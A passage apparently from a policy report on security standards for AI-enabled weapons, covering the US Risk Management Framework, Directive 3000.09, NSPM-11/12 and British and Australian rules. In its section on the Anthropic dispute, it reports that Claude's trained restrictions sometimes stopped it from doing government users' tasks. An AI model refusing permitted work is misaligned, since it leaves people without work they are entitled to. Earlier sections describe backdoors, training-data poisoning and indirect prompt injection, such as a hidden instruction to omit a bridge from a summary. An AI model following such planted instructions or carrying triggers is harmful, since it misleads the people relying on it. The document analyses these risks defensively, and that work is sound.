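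Woo and Lee suggest several defences, including training the detector on images that contain patches, searching vehicle surfaces for abnormal patterns, and checking whether detections stay consistent from one video frame to the next. They did not test any of these. A second kind of sensor should also help, because a paper patch that confuses an ordinary camera does little to hide a warm engine from a thermal one. As with satellite navigation, the software has to compare the two sensors' readings and react when they differ.

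An enemy can use decoys without knowing anything about the model. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported, citing Ukrainian officials, that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Those decoys fooled people, or at least a targeting process that included people, so the weakness is not unique to AI. A thermal camera would expose a cold wooden launcher, but an enemy can add a heater.

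When the sensors disagree, the drone needs a safe fallback, such as breaking off the attack and prompting the operator to look again. This protects a bus that the classifier has mistaken for an armoured vehicle. It also gives the enemy an easy defence, since any pattern that causes enough doubt will stop the strike. A requirement should therefore set a much stricter limit on attacking the wrong object than on missing a real target.

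### Poisoned training data and backdoors

Adversarial patterns exploit weaknesses that a model picked up by accident, but an attacker who can reach the training data can also add weaknesses deliberately. The crude method is to mislabel many images, which makes the model worse overall and should show up in ordinary testing. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a trigger the attacker chose appears.

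Suppose the example drone's manufacturer trains its classifier on 100,000 images. A dishonest contractor adds a small orange square to 300 pictures of armoured vehicles and labels them "bus". The classifier learns to recognise armoured vehicles, but also to classify those with an orange square as buses. The tampering doesn't lower its acceptance test scores, because none of the test images contain the square. The enemy can then paint orange squares on its armoured vehicles so that the drone mistakes them for buses.

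In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg did much the same with a detector for American traffic signs. It recognised ordinary signs almost as well as a detector without the backdoor, but misread more than 90 percent of stop signs carrying the trigger, a small sticker, as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector misread that sign too. A test on one sign is weak evidence of how backdoors perform in field conditions, but a backdoor may well work better outdoors than an adversarial pattern does, because the attacker can choose a simple, bold trigger and train the model to respond to it from many angles.

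Requiring that nearly all training data come from trusted sources may not keep backdoors out of a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the finding may not carry over to image classifiers. If it does, a rule that 99.9 percent of the data must be clean would be no protection, because the remaining 0.1 percent of a million images is 1,000 images.

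The main defence is data provenance, a record of where each image came from, who labelled it and whether anyone has changed it since. This record makes tampering easier to trace, and if investigators find a bad contractor, they can remove everything it supplied and retrain the model. But provenance can't show whether the scene in an image was set up to mislead the model. This is a risk for a military that retrains its classifiers on combat footage, because the enemy controls how its vehicles are painted and positioned and may have chosen both to deceive the classifier.

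The U.S. Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) states that defence organisations must protect the integrity and confidentiality of an AI system's training data, inputs and outputs, and warns that models could otherwise make "misinformed choices". Each programme decides which of the guide's listed protective measures are appropriate and feasible.

Model signing doesn't protect against a backdoor that was already in the model when the manufacturer signed it. Testing can also miss a backdoor, because examiners don't know which trigger to try. A black-and-white square ten pixels wide has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, more than 10³⁰. Researchers have developed ways to search a model for likely triggers that are far quicker than trying every pattern, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor.

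### Instructions hidden in text

Planning staff can use language models to summarise reports, translate intercepted messages or suggest targets, though these models don't usually steer drones. A language model receives its user's instructions and any documents as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An enemy can therefore put instructions in a document, and the model may follow them. If a staff officer asks for a summary of captured papers, and one of them contains an instruction to leave out any mention of a certain bridge, the summary may omit the bridge.

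Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, and it has affected widely used products. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions, and when the employee later asked Copilot an unrelated question, Copilot could leak internal data to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

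Developers have tried training models to ignore such instructions and filtering the instructions out before they reach the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against hidden instructions and related tricks, adapting their attacks to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, though most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. As with false satellite signals, a defence that stops a fixed set of known attacks may fail against an attacker who studies it.

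Limiting what the model can do is more dependable. A model that reads captured documents should have no permission to change a target list or send an order, and its summaries should link each statement to the original passage so that a person can check it. An examiner can easily test these restrictions by inspecting the permissions. They don't help when the summary leaves out the bridge, because an officer can't check a passage that the summary never mentions. A second summary from a different model might reveal the omission, unless the same hidden instruction works on both models.

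### Tampered parts and dishonest insiders

People with legitimate access cause some of the most serious failures. In September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon, many of them carried by Hezbollah members. Israel had supplied the pagers through front companies, with explosives hidden in the batteries. The pagers had worked normally until then, so they would have passed an ordinary acceptance test. A supplier could hide a fault in a drone's motor controller or radio in the same way, to be triggered by a date, a place or a coded signal.

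Buyers can take apart or X-ray a random sample of parts and compare them with a trusted reference. Sampling works well if a supplier has tampered with the whole batch, but poorly if the supplier has tampered with only a few parts. If 5 drones in a delivery of 1,000 have an altered part and the buyer takes apart 50 drones at random, the chance of finding at least one altered part is only about 23 percent. Buying critical parts from two independent suppliers limits the damage but costs more.

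Software insiders can also spend years preparing an attack. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. He had investigated because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the volunteer maintainer's trust before releasing the compromised versions. Checking the project's signatures would not have exposed the backdoor, because Jia Tan was authorised to sign releases.

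Two rules would make this kind of sabotage harder. A second engineer should have to approve every change, so that one dishonest person can't make it alone. An independent team should also rebuild the software from its source code and check that the result matches what the manufacturer shipped. Part of the XZ backdoor was in the released package but missing from the public source code, so a careful comparison could have exposed it. An examiner can check whether a manufacturer followed both rules without knowing what the sabotage looks like, so they suit a public standard better than an instruction to "address insider threats".

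### The F-35 "kill switch" debate

Suppliers also have legitimate power over weapons after delivery. That power became a public issue in March 2025, when the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. European newspapers asked whether it could also remotely disable its allies' F-35 fighters. The question matters to Australia, which has 72 F-35s.

Belgium's defence chief, General Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication that the F-35 could be disabled remotely, and the Swiss defence department said nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics from outside. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, referred journalists to those statements. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours* dates the Pentagon's denial to 18 March. "There is no kill switch," the F-35 Joint Program Office said in the statement, which Breaking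 Defense (2025) described as an attempt to reassure foreign partners.

Nobody has published evidence that exported F-35s contain a kill switch. The denials come mostly from parties with a reason to calm the debate, and the public can't check them because the aircraft's software is classified. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that the United States doesn't need one, because it could disable a foreign fleet fairly quickly by withdrawing support.

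Much of this dependence is in software. Before a mission, ground crews load the F-35 with data files that include details of enemy air defences, and the aircraft uses them to plan a route that is hard to detect. A unit in the United States programs and tests these files for foreign operators. Australia and other countries pay for this unit, but US policy bars them from running independent tests outside the continental United States. According to the defence analyst Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory and was definitively refused in 2009.

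Hardware creates similar ties, because many of the aircraft's electronic units are sealed for export-control reasons and operators must send them to designated facilities for repair. In 2019 the United States removed its partner Turkey from the programme for buying Russian air defence missiles, and blocked delivery of aircraft that Turkey had paid for. Israel negotiated the right to install its own software, do its own heavy maintenance and fly outside the shared logistics network, but it still needs foreign spare parts.

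Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, accepts the dependence is real but doubts it is Europe's main problem. A country that also relies on the United States for targeting, satellite communications and munitions would be in serious trouble with or without its F-35s. The Swiss defence department says full independence would require developing the entire system at home, which it considers unrealistic.

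An AI-enabled drone could depend on its supplier even more than a piloted F-35 does. Its classifier needs retraining whenever the enemy introduces new vehicles or camouflage, and the buyer may have neither the training data nor the computers to do it. A security standard can't remove that dependence, but it could require the supplier to declare which functions need its continued support and how long the weapon works without it. Testers could then disconnect a drone from the supplier for, say, 90 days and record what stops working. They could also check that the supplier has no undeclared remote access, but they would need to examine the software as well as the network traffic, because a hidden channel may carry no traffic until someone uses it.

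### The Anthropic designation

A supplier may also openly prohibit certain uses of its product, and American courts have disagreed about whether that makes the supplier a security risk. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be.

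On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. Within a week, a formal letter barred the company from supplying the department's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. Because the department relied on two laws, Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts.

**The government's case.** In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael described AI models as highly vulnerable to manipulation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box" that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also objected that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, made a broader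 argument about the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). On this view, a supplier can be an operational risk even if it plans no sabotage.

Anthropic said that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and could not see what users typed. It said the model is static, so Anthropic can change it only by training a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The company also said it had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

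Anthropic won the first ruling. On 27 August 2026, in an *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had offered no evidence to rebut Anthropic's account of its lack of access. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and was relying instead on its lack of trust in the company. The law at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The judge held that this means covert acts, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by publicly disputing contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

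On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. The majority rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

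The two courts weighed similar episodes very differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described refusals by Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. The judge also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation, but that nobody had identified any attempt to stop it. Anthropic's chief executive later confirmed that the company had no objection.

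The fear of hidden backdoors is technically sound, since experiments like *BadNets* show that a compromised model can pass ordinary tests. But it applies to every supplier, as the government's concession implies, and is a reason to examine all their models in the same way. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in openly refusing two uses. A buyer can reasonably reject a supplier over that, and the California judge agreed that the department was free to choose another one. Excluding a company as a security risk is a much more serious step, and neither ruling rested on evidence that Anthropic had planted a malfunction.

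The dispute also didn't produce a security requirement that a model could pass or fail. Both laws are public and binding, but they let a senior official exclude a supplier after deciding that this is necessary for national security and that milder measures aren't reasonably available. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Those descriptions fit any large language model, and neither law specifies how predictable a model must be for its supplier to avoid exclusion.

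CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects to the appeals ruling for a related reason. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) argues that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic contends that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

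On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

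## The view that general security rules, tailored to each weapon, are enough

The US military has long had a routine procedure for deciding whether a computer system is secure enough to use. For a payroll database, a warship or an armed drone, officials adapt a standard set of security controls to the system, test the result and decide whether to authorise the system. The official American view is, in effect, that AI-enabled weapons need competent specialists who follow this procedure, and that a separate public minimum would add little.

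### Why one list might not suit every weapon

A torpedo can't receive satellite signals under water, so testing it with false ones would be useless. A ship's last-defense gun against incoming missiles has seconds to fire, so requiring it to stop and ask an operator whenever its sensors disagree could lead to the ship being sunk. For the example drone, a pause like that usually does little harm. A list of only the security measures that suit all three weapons would be very short, while a list that fully protected each of them would require every weapon to have measures it doesn't need.

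Some measures that make sense in an office are dangerous on a weapon. NIST SP 800-53, the main American catalogue of security measures, comes from a civilian agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and includes a measure that locks a screen after a period of inactivity. A drone operator who has watched a road for twenty minutes without touching the keyboard could be locked out just as a bus comes into view. A team that can tailor the list will drop the screen lock, record why, and perhaps post a guard at the door instead. Another measure blocks an account after several failed logins. If it were applied to a radio link, an enemy could shut out the real operator by sending a burst of bad commands.

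Tailoring can also make the rules stricter. If enemy jamming improves, a programme team can raise its own requirement without waiting for a change in the law. Supporters add that a named official who must sign for the remaining risk will think harder than one who only confirms that a weapon passed a checklist. They also say that suppliers who face a fixed minimum tend to do no more than meet it.

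The variety of weapons is a much stronger argument for tailoring some security measures than others. How far a false signal may push a weapon off course before triggering an alarm depends on the weapon. But no weapon benefits from accepting commands from unauthorized senders or running software its manufacturer never approved. A rule can also allow for variety by stating a condition, as the EU does when it exempts tethered civil drones from its requirement for a protected control link.

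### How the example drone would get its authorisation

The American procedure is called the Risk Management Framework. The drone's team begins with categorisation, rating the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality (someone reads what they shouldn't), integrity (someone alters what they shouldn't) or availability (the system stops working). Each rating is low, moderate or high.

For the example drone, leaked video might reveal where a patrol is, so the team could rate confidentiality as moderate. A forged command or an altered classifier could kill the wrong people, so integrity is high. Availability is harder to judge because losing one cheap drone matters little, but losing twenty through a single ground station could matter a great deal. Suppose the team settles on moderate. Under DoD's AI tailoring guide, the exact ratings depend on the system's mission, the effect on that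 mission and the information the system handles, so another team with a similar drone could reasonably choose differently.

The team then uses CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for American military and intelligence systems. Its tables list the measures, or "controls", from SP 800-53 that go with each rating. Civilian agencies apply the highest of a system's three ratings to everything, but CNSSI 1253 keeps the ratings separate. That allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, so the drone can have the strictest integrity controls without the strictest confidentiality controls. According to DoD, an October 2023 memorandum requires every part of the department to select controls this way.

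SP 800-53 contains more than a thousand controls and optional enhancements, and many of them have blanks for the organisation to fill in. The control on fixing flaws requires an organisation to install security updates within a period it chooses. An enhancement to the control on wireless links calls for cryptographic protection against deliberate interference, at an "organization-defined level of protection". That is about as close as the catalogue comes to a jamming standard for the drone's radio. NIST's standard baselines leave out the wireless control, so a team may have to add it when it tailors them. CNSS and the department fill in some blanks centrally, and the programme fills in the rest.

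The entries in the last column of this table are invented, but they show what tailoring could produce.

| Concern | What the catalogue leaves open | What the drone's team might write |
|---|---|---|
| Security updates | How soon to install them | 48 hours for the ground station, 60 days for the drone |
| Interference with the radio link | The level of protection | The link must hold at 5 km against a jammer of a stated power |
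| Screen lock | How long the operator may be idle | Not applied, because a guard controls access to the station |

An examiner could test the first two entries, so tailoring can produce a precise pass mark. But that mark applies only to this drone, and the next team may specify 90 days and a weaker jammer.

After the engineers build in the controls, assessors check them, for instance by sending the drone forged commands. The authorising official receives the security plan, the test results and a list of weaknesses the team still has to fix, with a date for fixing each one. The official can approve the drone, approve it with conditions or refuse.

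DoD puts some limits on this discretion. Teams may not use tailoring to skip steps or accept "unmanageable risks". They must document every departure from the baseline in the security plan and track any resulting unmitigated risk until they close it. A team that ignored the radio link would therefore have trouble getting approval. But no numerical threshold separates a manageable risk from an unmanageable one, so the outcome depends heavily on the official's judgement and technical knowledge.

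After a system is authorised, teams reassess its controls every year and may change its rating if its mission or data changes. This schedule doesn't suit a weapon with a learned model well. If the manufacturer retrains the classifier every two weeks on new footage, it produces 26 versions between annual reviews, and any of them could contain a new backdoor. The team therefore has to decide in advance which changes need a new security test, and that decision can also be tailored.

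### What the department has added for AI

SP 800-53 covers computers in general, and most of its controls would protect a classifier's files without making the classifier any harder to fool. The department's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* of July 2025 is meant to address this. It matches known attacks on AI, largely from a public catalogue called MITRE ATLAS, to controls in CNSSI 1253 for each stage of a system's life, from design to monitoring. A team unfamiliar with data poisoning would at least learn from the guide that it is a risk.

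DoD writes of the listed measures that "it is up to stakeholders to select which ones to apply," and each defence organisation may set its own risk tolerance within departmental policy. Systems already in operation don't have to comply retroactively, although their owners should use the guide in annual reviews and, where feasible, in upgrades. Every AI system must still be assessed and authorised, whichever measures stakeholders select.

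The guide also leaves performance expectations to other documents. A team might follow it carefully, test the classifier against patterned sheets on car roofs, and find that the classifier misses 40 percent of the vehicles. The team could not determine from the guide whether that was acceptable.

The guide encourages teams to consider inheritance, which means counting protections that another part of the system already provides. If the ground station's network has strong access controls, the classifier running on it may inherit them, so the team needn't build them again. But the network has no defence against a roof painted to fool the classifier, so the classifier can't inherit one. An authorising official who sees a long list of inherited controls could overestimate how well the model itself can resist attack.

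In September 2025 the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct as the successor to the Risk Management Framework, which it criticised for relying too much on static checklists and manual work. The Construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and relies on automation and continuous monitoring, so that officials can follow a system's condition from day to day instead of reading a file that may be years old. That would be a clear improvement for a classifier that changes every two weeks.

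The published outline of the Construct also makes "critical controls" one of its ten principles, which suggests that some measures matter too much to trade away. But it doesn't list controls that every weapon must have or give any thresholds. Continuous monitoring may be hard on a drone that sits in a crate without a connection and then flies once.

The department is still adding to these rules. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved procedures for AI-assisted software development that took effect on 8 September 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). In the 2026 defence authorisation act, Congress also required the department to develop standards and frameworks for its use of AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

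### Directive 3000.09

The rule that deals most directly with AI-enabled weapons is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so it covers the example drone even though an operator approves each strike. It doesn't apply to unarmed drones or to software that isn't a weapon system. A language model that summarises captured documents for planning staff would probably fall outside it, even if its summary led to a strike.

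Designers must give a weapon cybersecurity and anti-tamper measures appropriate to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by unauthorised people. Anti-tamper measures make it harder for someone who has the hardware to extract its secrets or alter it. For example, a chip can erase a drone's radio key when someone opens the casing. The central idea of tailoring is to scale protection to consequences, so a drone with a large warhead should have better protection than one with a small charge.

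For weapons that use AI, the armed services must also design the system to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". This clause covers paint patterns that fool a classifier and false satellite signals, two threats that many general security rules don't mention.

The testing provisions are demanding in principle. Weapons must work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This is a better standard than testing against a fixed set of attacks, because Panda's automated search easily found false signals that a drone's detectors missed. Testing must include repeated cyber tests, and it must continue after the weapon enters service if later changes could weaken critical safety features.

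But the Department of Defense requires tests of the AI only to confirm that it is robust "according to design requirements", which the programme itself writes. If the programme requires the drone's classifier to recognise 60 percent of vehicles carrying a printed pattern, a classifier that recognises 61 percent passes, even though another programme could require 95 percent. The directive sets no figure for either programme to meet on spoofing, jamming, takeover or adversarial examples. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also notes that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

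The department planned to develop such figures. The directive lists "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons among its research priorities, and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing that work. The same official must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of these weapons that isn't AI. The department's policy therefore assumes that some common thresholds are possible and useful, which weakens the claim that weapons differ too much to have any. The directive doesn't require officials to publish these thresholds.

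The directive also relies on one standard that does contain numbers, Military Standard 882E, which covers accidents. It classes an accident that could kill someone as catastrophic. The risk of such an accident is "high" if the chance of it during an item's life is at least one in a thousand, and "serious" if the chance is between one in a thousand and one in a million. The rating helps determine how senior an official must be to accept the risk, but even a high rating doesn't automatically keep the weapon out of service. These figures suit accidents better than attacks, because an enemy who discovers a one-in-a-million fault may be able to trigger it every time.

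Before fielding an autonomous weapon, officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This security-related requirement helps a manufacturer respond when an enemy changes how its vehicles look, for example by painting orange squares on them. But it also makes the update channel more useful to an intruder, so such a weapon needs strong signature checks on its updates to be safe.

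Senior officials must generally conduct an extra review of an autonomous weapon before formal development and another before fielding. At the second review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the team has implemented the security measures and has a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and data. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. The example drone is exempt from these reviews as long as an operator selects each target, but it must still meet the design and testing requirements.

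The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only that review, so it wouldn't excuse a programme from building in cybersecurity or testing it. Outsiders can't easily find out how often officials use the waiver or what problems reviewers find. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to share information about specific weapons in the review process.

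### The missing revision and NSPM-11

The 2023 directive may not last much longer. The White House ordered a revision in NSPM-11, its memorandum of 5 June 2026. As far as the public knows, that revision is three months overdue, so nobody outside the government can say whether it will keep the security clauses. The memorandum requires the department to issue the update but not to publish it.

The memorandum gives reason to expect either outcome. It requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, for AI across the national security agencies, and the directive's security clauses fit that aim well. It also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official in a hurry might treat long tests against adaptive enemies as one of those barriers. Just Security argued in July for updating the directive's definitions rather than overhauling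 them.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon so that it killed American troops or local civilians. If the incident turned a host country against the United States, American forces might lose access to bases there, which gives the adversary a further motive. Gallego asked how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of such manipulation, and whether it had assessed adversaries' intentions. His concern is a reason to test for attacks that make a weapon strike the wrong target, as well as attacks that stop it from working.

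In NSPM-11, the White House also directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Foreign F-35 operators lack roughly this kind of independence from their supplier. Examiners could test part of this requirement by disconnecting a weapon from its supplier.

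Other terms are much looser. The memorandum requires AI systems to be robust, and defines robustness as the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", but doesn't specify the level. A drone that found only one vehicle in ten, regardless of the weather or what the enemy did, would arguably meet the definition.

More detail should come from two further documents that the White House ordered, due within 120 days, by 3 October. One is a strategy with guidance that sets "baseline AI security practices" for the national security agencies. The other is a set of standard test methods for AI, including ways to verify that high-security systems meet requirements. Together they could supply much of what the existing rules lack. It is unclear whether officials met the deadline. The public may never see the test methods, because the memorandum allows officials to classify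 them and calls for publication only "where appropriate".

### NSPM-12 and the baseline for national security systems

A week after NSPM-11, the president signed a second memorandum that comes closer to a general minimum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) requires every national security system to meet or exceed NIST's cybersecurity standards unless CNSS provides otherwise. Agencies must also comply with CNSS directives and keep an inventory of their systems. National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) reports that the rules also apply to contractors who operate such systems for an agency.

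The memorandum covers weapons because it takes its definition from a federal statute, 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), under which national security systems include information systems involving "equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system". Security Buzz's *NSPM-12 Rewires the Governance of America's Most Sensitive Cyber Networks* interprets NIST's definition the same way. The example drone's onboard computer and ground station would both qualify once the US military used them.

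NSPM-12 even preserves one exact minimum, in that it makes the policy CNSSP 15 the standard for commercial encryption on national security systems. Under that policy, the National Security Agency (NSA) publishes a list of approved algorithms and key sizes, such as the AES cipher with a 256-bit key. An examiner can check whether a drone's radio uses an approved cipher. This is good evidence that a published minimum can work across very different systems, at least where they can all use the same mathematics. It wouldn't prevent every mistake, because a manufacturer could still put the same 256-bit key in all twenty drones.

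The rest of the baseline is more flexible. CNSS can adapt or replace NIST's standards, which already contain blanks and allow tailoring. The memorandum also bars implementing measures from impeding the department's activities. A commander could try to use that clause against a security rule that grounded an urgently needed weapon. However, the director of the NSA can issue emergency orders to protect a system from a serious threat, which could include ordering an agency to take a vulnerable drone fleet offline.

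The baseline is also under review. CNSS had 90 days to examine all its existing instructions, including CNSSI 1253, and then another 90 to withdraw or harmonise any it thought needed it. If both periods run in full, the second ends on 9 December 2026. The White House requires an online portal where all owners and operators of national security systems can access the committee's guidance. The memorandum doesn't mention public access to the portal.

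### Britain's version of the same approach

Britain also relies on general rules that each programme applies to its own system. The Ministry of Defence's main rulebook for AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, sets duties for governing, developing and checking AI throughout its life, and applies to office software as well as weapons. The Cove dates version 1.1 to 13 November 2024 and summarises the rulebook's position on human control as "appropriate human oversight".

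JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. The fifth, reliability, requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" and to perform within acceptable limits that officials regularly review. The word "demonstrably" usefully puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to use the system. But the principle doesn't set the limits itself, much as the American directive doesn't define "acceptable levels" of risk.

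The ministry adopted a general approach to cybersecurity, called Secure by Design, in 2023. Previously, a specialist accreditor approved each system before use. Now the programme's leaders are responsible for the security risk from the first design to disposal, and teams assess their own progress against published principles, such as managing risk continuously and controlling the supply chain.

The change was sound because a certificate issued on the day of delivery encourages teams to treat security as a last step, and it provides little assurance about a system whose software will change every month. But Britain also gave up a clear point at which someone independent of the programme could refuse approval. A British team could apply Secure by Design conscientiously to the example drone and produce excellent radio security, or it could overrate its own work, and nobody could tell from the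 published principles which had happened.

### The four tests applied

| Document | Published? | Binding? | Testable? | About AI weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes | Yes, but "appropriate" leaves wide discretion | No | Yes |
| CNSSI 1253 with SP 800-53 | Yes, but not each programme's choices | Until a team tailors a control out | Often, once someone fills in the blanks | No |
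| AI Tailoring Guide | Yes | No | Mostly no | No, all defence AI |
| Risk Management Construct | In outline | As department policy | No | No |
| NSPM-11 | Yes, except a classified annex | On agencies | Partly, on supplier access | No, all national security AI |
| NSPM-12 | Yes | On agencies, unless CNSS provides otherwise | Partly | No, all national security systems |
| CNSSP 15 encryption rules | Yes | Yes, with possible exceptions | Yes | No |
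| JSP 936 | Yes | On the Ministry of Defence | No | No, all defence AI |
| Secure by Design | Yes | On the ministry's programmes | No | No |

No document passes all four tests. A defender of tailoring could fairly object that these rules are meant to work together. Directive 3000.09 requires resistance to spoofing and adversarial attacks, CNSSI 1253 supplies the controls, the Tailoring Guide suggests which ones suit AI, and the authorising official can refuse a drone that falls short. This process may give the example drone strict, measurable requirements, including a time limit for updates and resistance to a jammer of known power.

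Those requirements would be in the drone's security plan, which the public doesn't normally see. The programme's own team would have proposed them, and they would apply only to that programme. Apart from auditors such as the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, few people outside the department could compare them with the requirements for a similar drone. The procedure can therefore set a minimum for each weapon without setting a common minimum for all AI-enabled weapons.

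The department could narrow that gap without abandoning tailoring. CNSSI 1253 already allows overlays, which adjust the baseline for a type of system, and one exists for space platforms. An overlay for armed drones could set the requirements that hardly vary between programmes, such as rejecting forged commands and unsigned software, and let each programme set its own limits on position error or jamming. The overlay would count as a public minimum only if it were published and teams could not remove those few requirements through tailoring.

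## Australia's approach: principles, internal controls and legal review

Australia's closest counterpart to Directive 3000.09 is an eleven-page policy that the Australian Department of Defence released in March 2026. It covers every kind of AI the military uses, including chatbots that draft emails and classifiers on armed drones, from the first research until disposal. Unlike the American directive, it doesn't mention adversarial attacks or spoofing, and its "Reliable and Secure" principle sets no measure or test for resilience. Australia mostly relies on named officials, internal controls and lawyers to keep insecure weapons out of service.

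### The 2026 policy settings

Under the policy, Defence must use AI lawfully, follow five principles and control risks in proportion to their likely and potential consequences. An Accountable Officer answers for an AI system at each stage of its life. For the example drone, this might be a design authority during development and a capability manager once the drone is in service. The policy's most concrete duty applies before the handover, when the outgoing officer must document and accept the drone's risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the incoming officer.

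This makes it harder for each department to claim that another was responsible. If a drone with a known weakness in its radio link struck a bus, investigators could find out who had accepted the weakness. Nobody could shift the blame to the model, because Defence holds that accountability "cannot be transferred to a technology". But the policy sets no limit on the risk an officer may accept, so two careful officers could examine the same radio link and reach opposite decisions, as two American authorising officials could.

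The controls include "robust" testing and evaluation, reviews after incidents, and reporting. The Accountable Officer also chooses how people will supervise the system, for example by approving each action or by watching and stepping in when necessary. A drone that can kill people should get stricter controls than an email assistant, but the policy doesn't list any controls that every weapon must have.

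Defence describes AI as a general-purpose technology that is still changing, and plans to adjust its controls as it does. Its purchases also vary widely, which is an argument for flexible controls. The Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force* reports that Defence announced in August 2025 that it was buying 300 drones from Australian companies for A$1.5 million, or about A$5,000 each. A month later the government announced A$1.7 billion for a fleet of Ghost Sharks, which are long-range autonomous submarines. A detailed rule that suited the drones could easily be wrong for the submarines.

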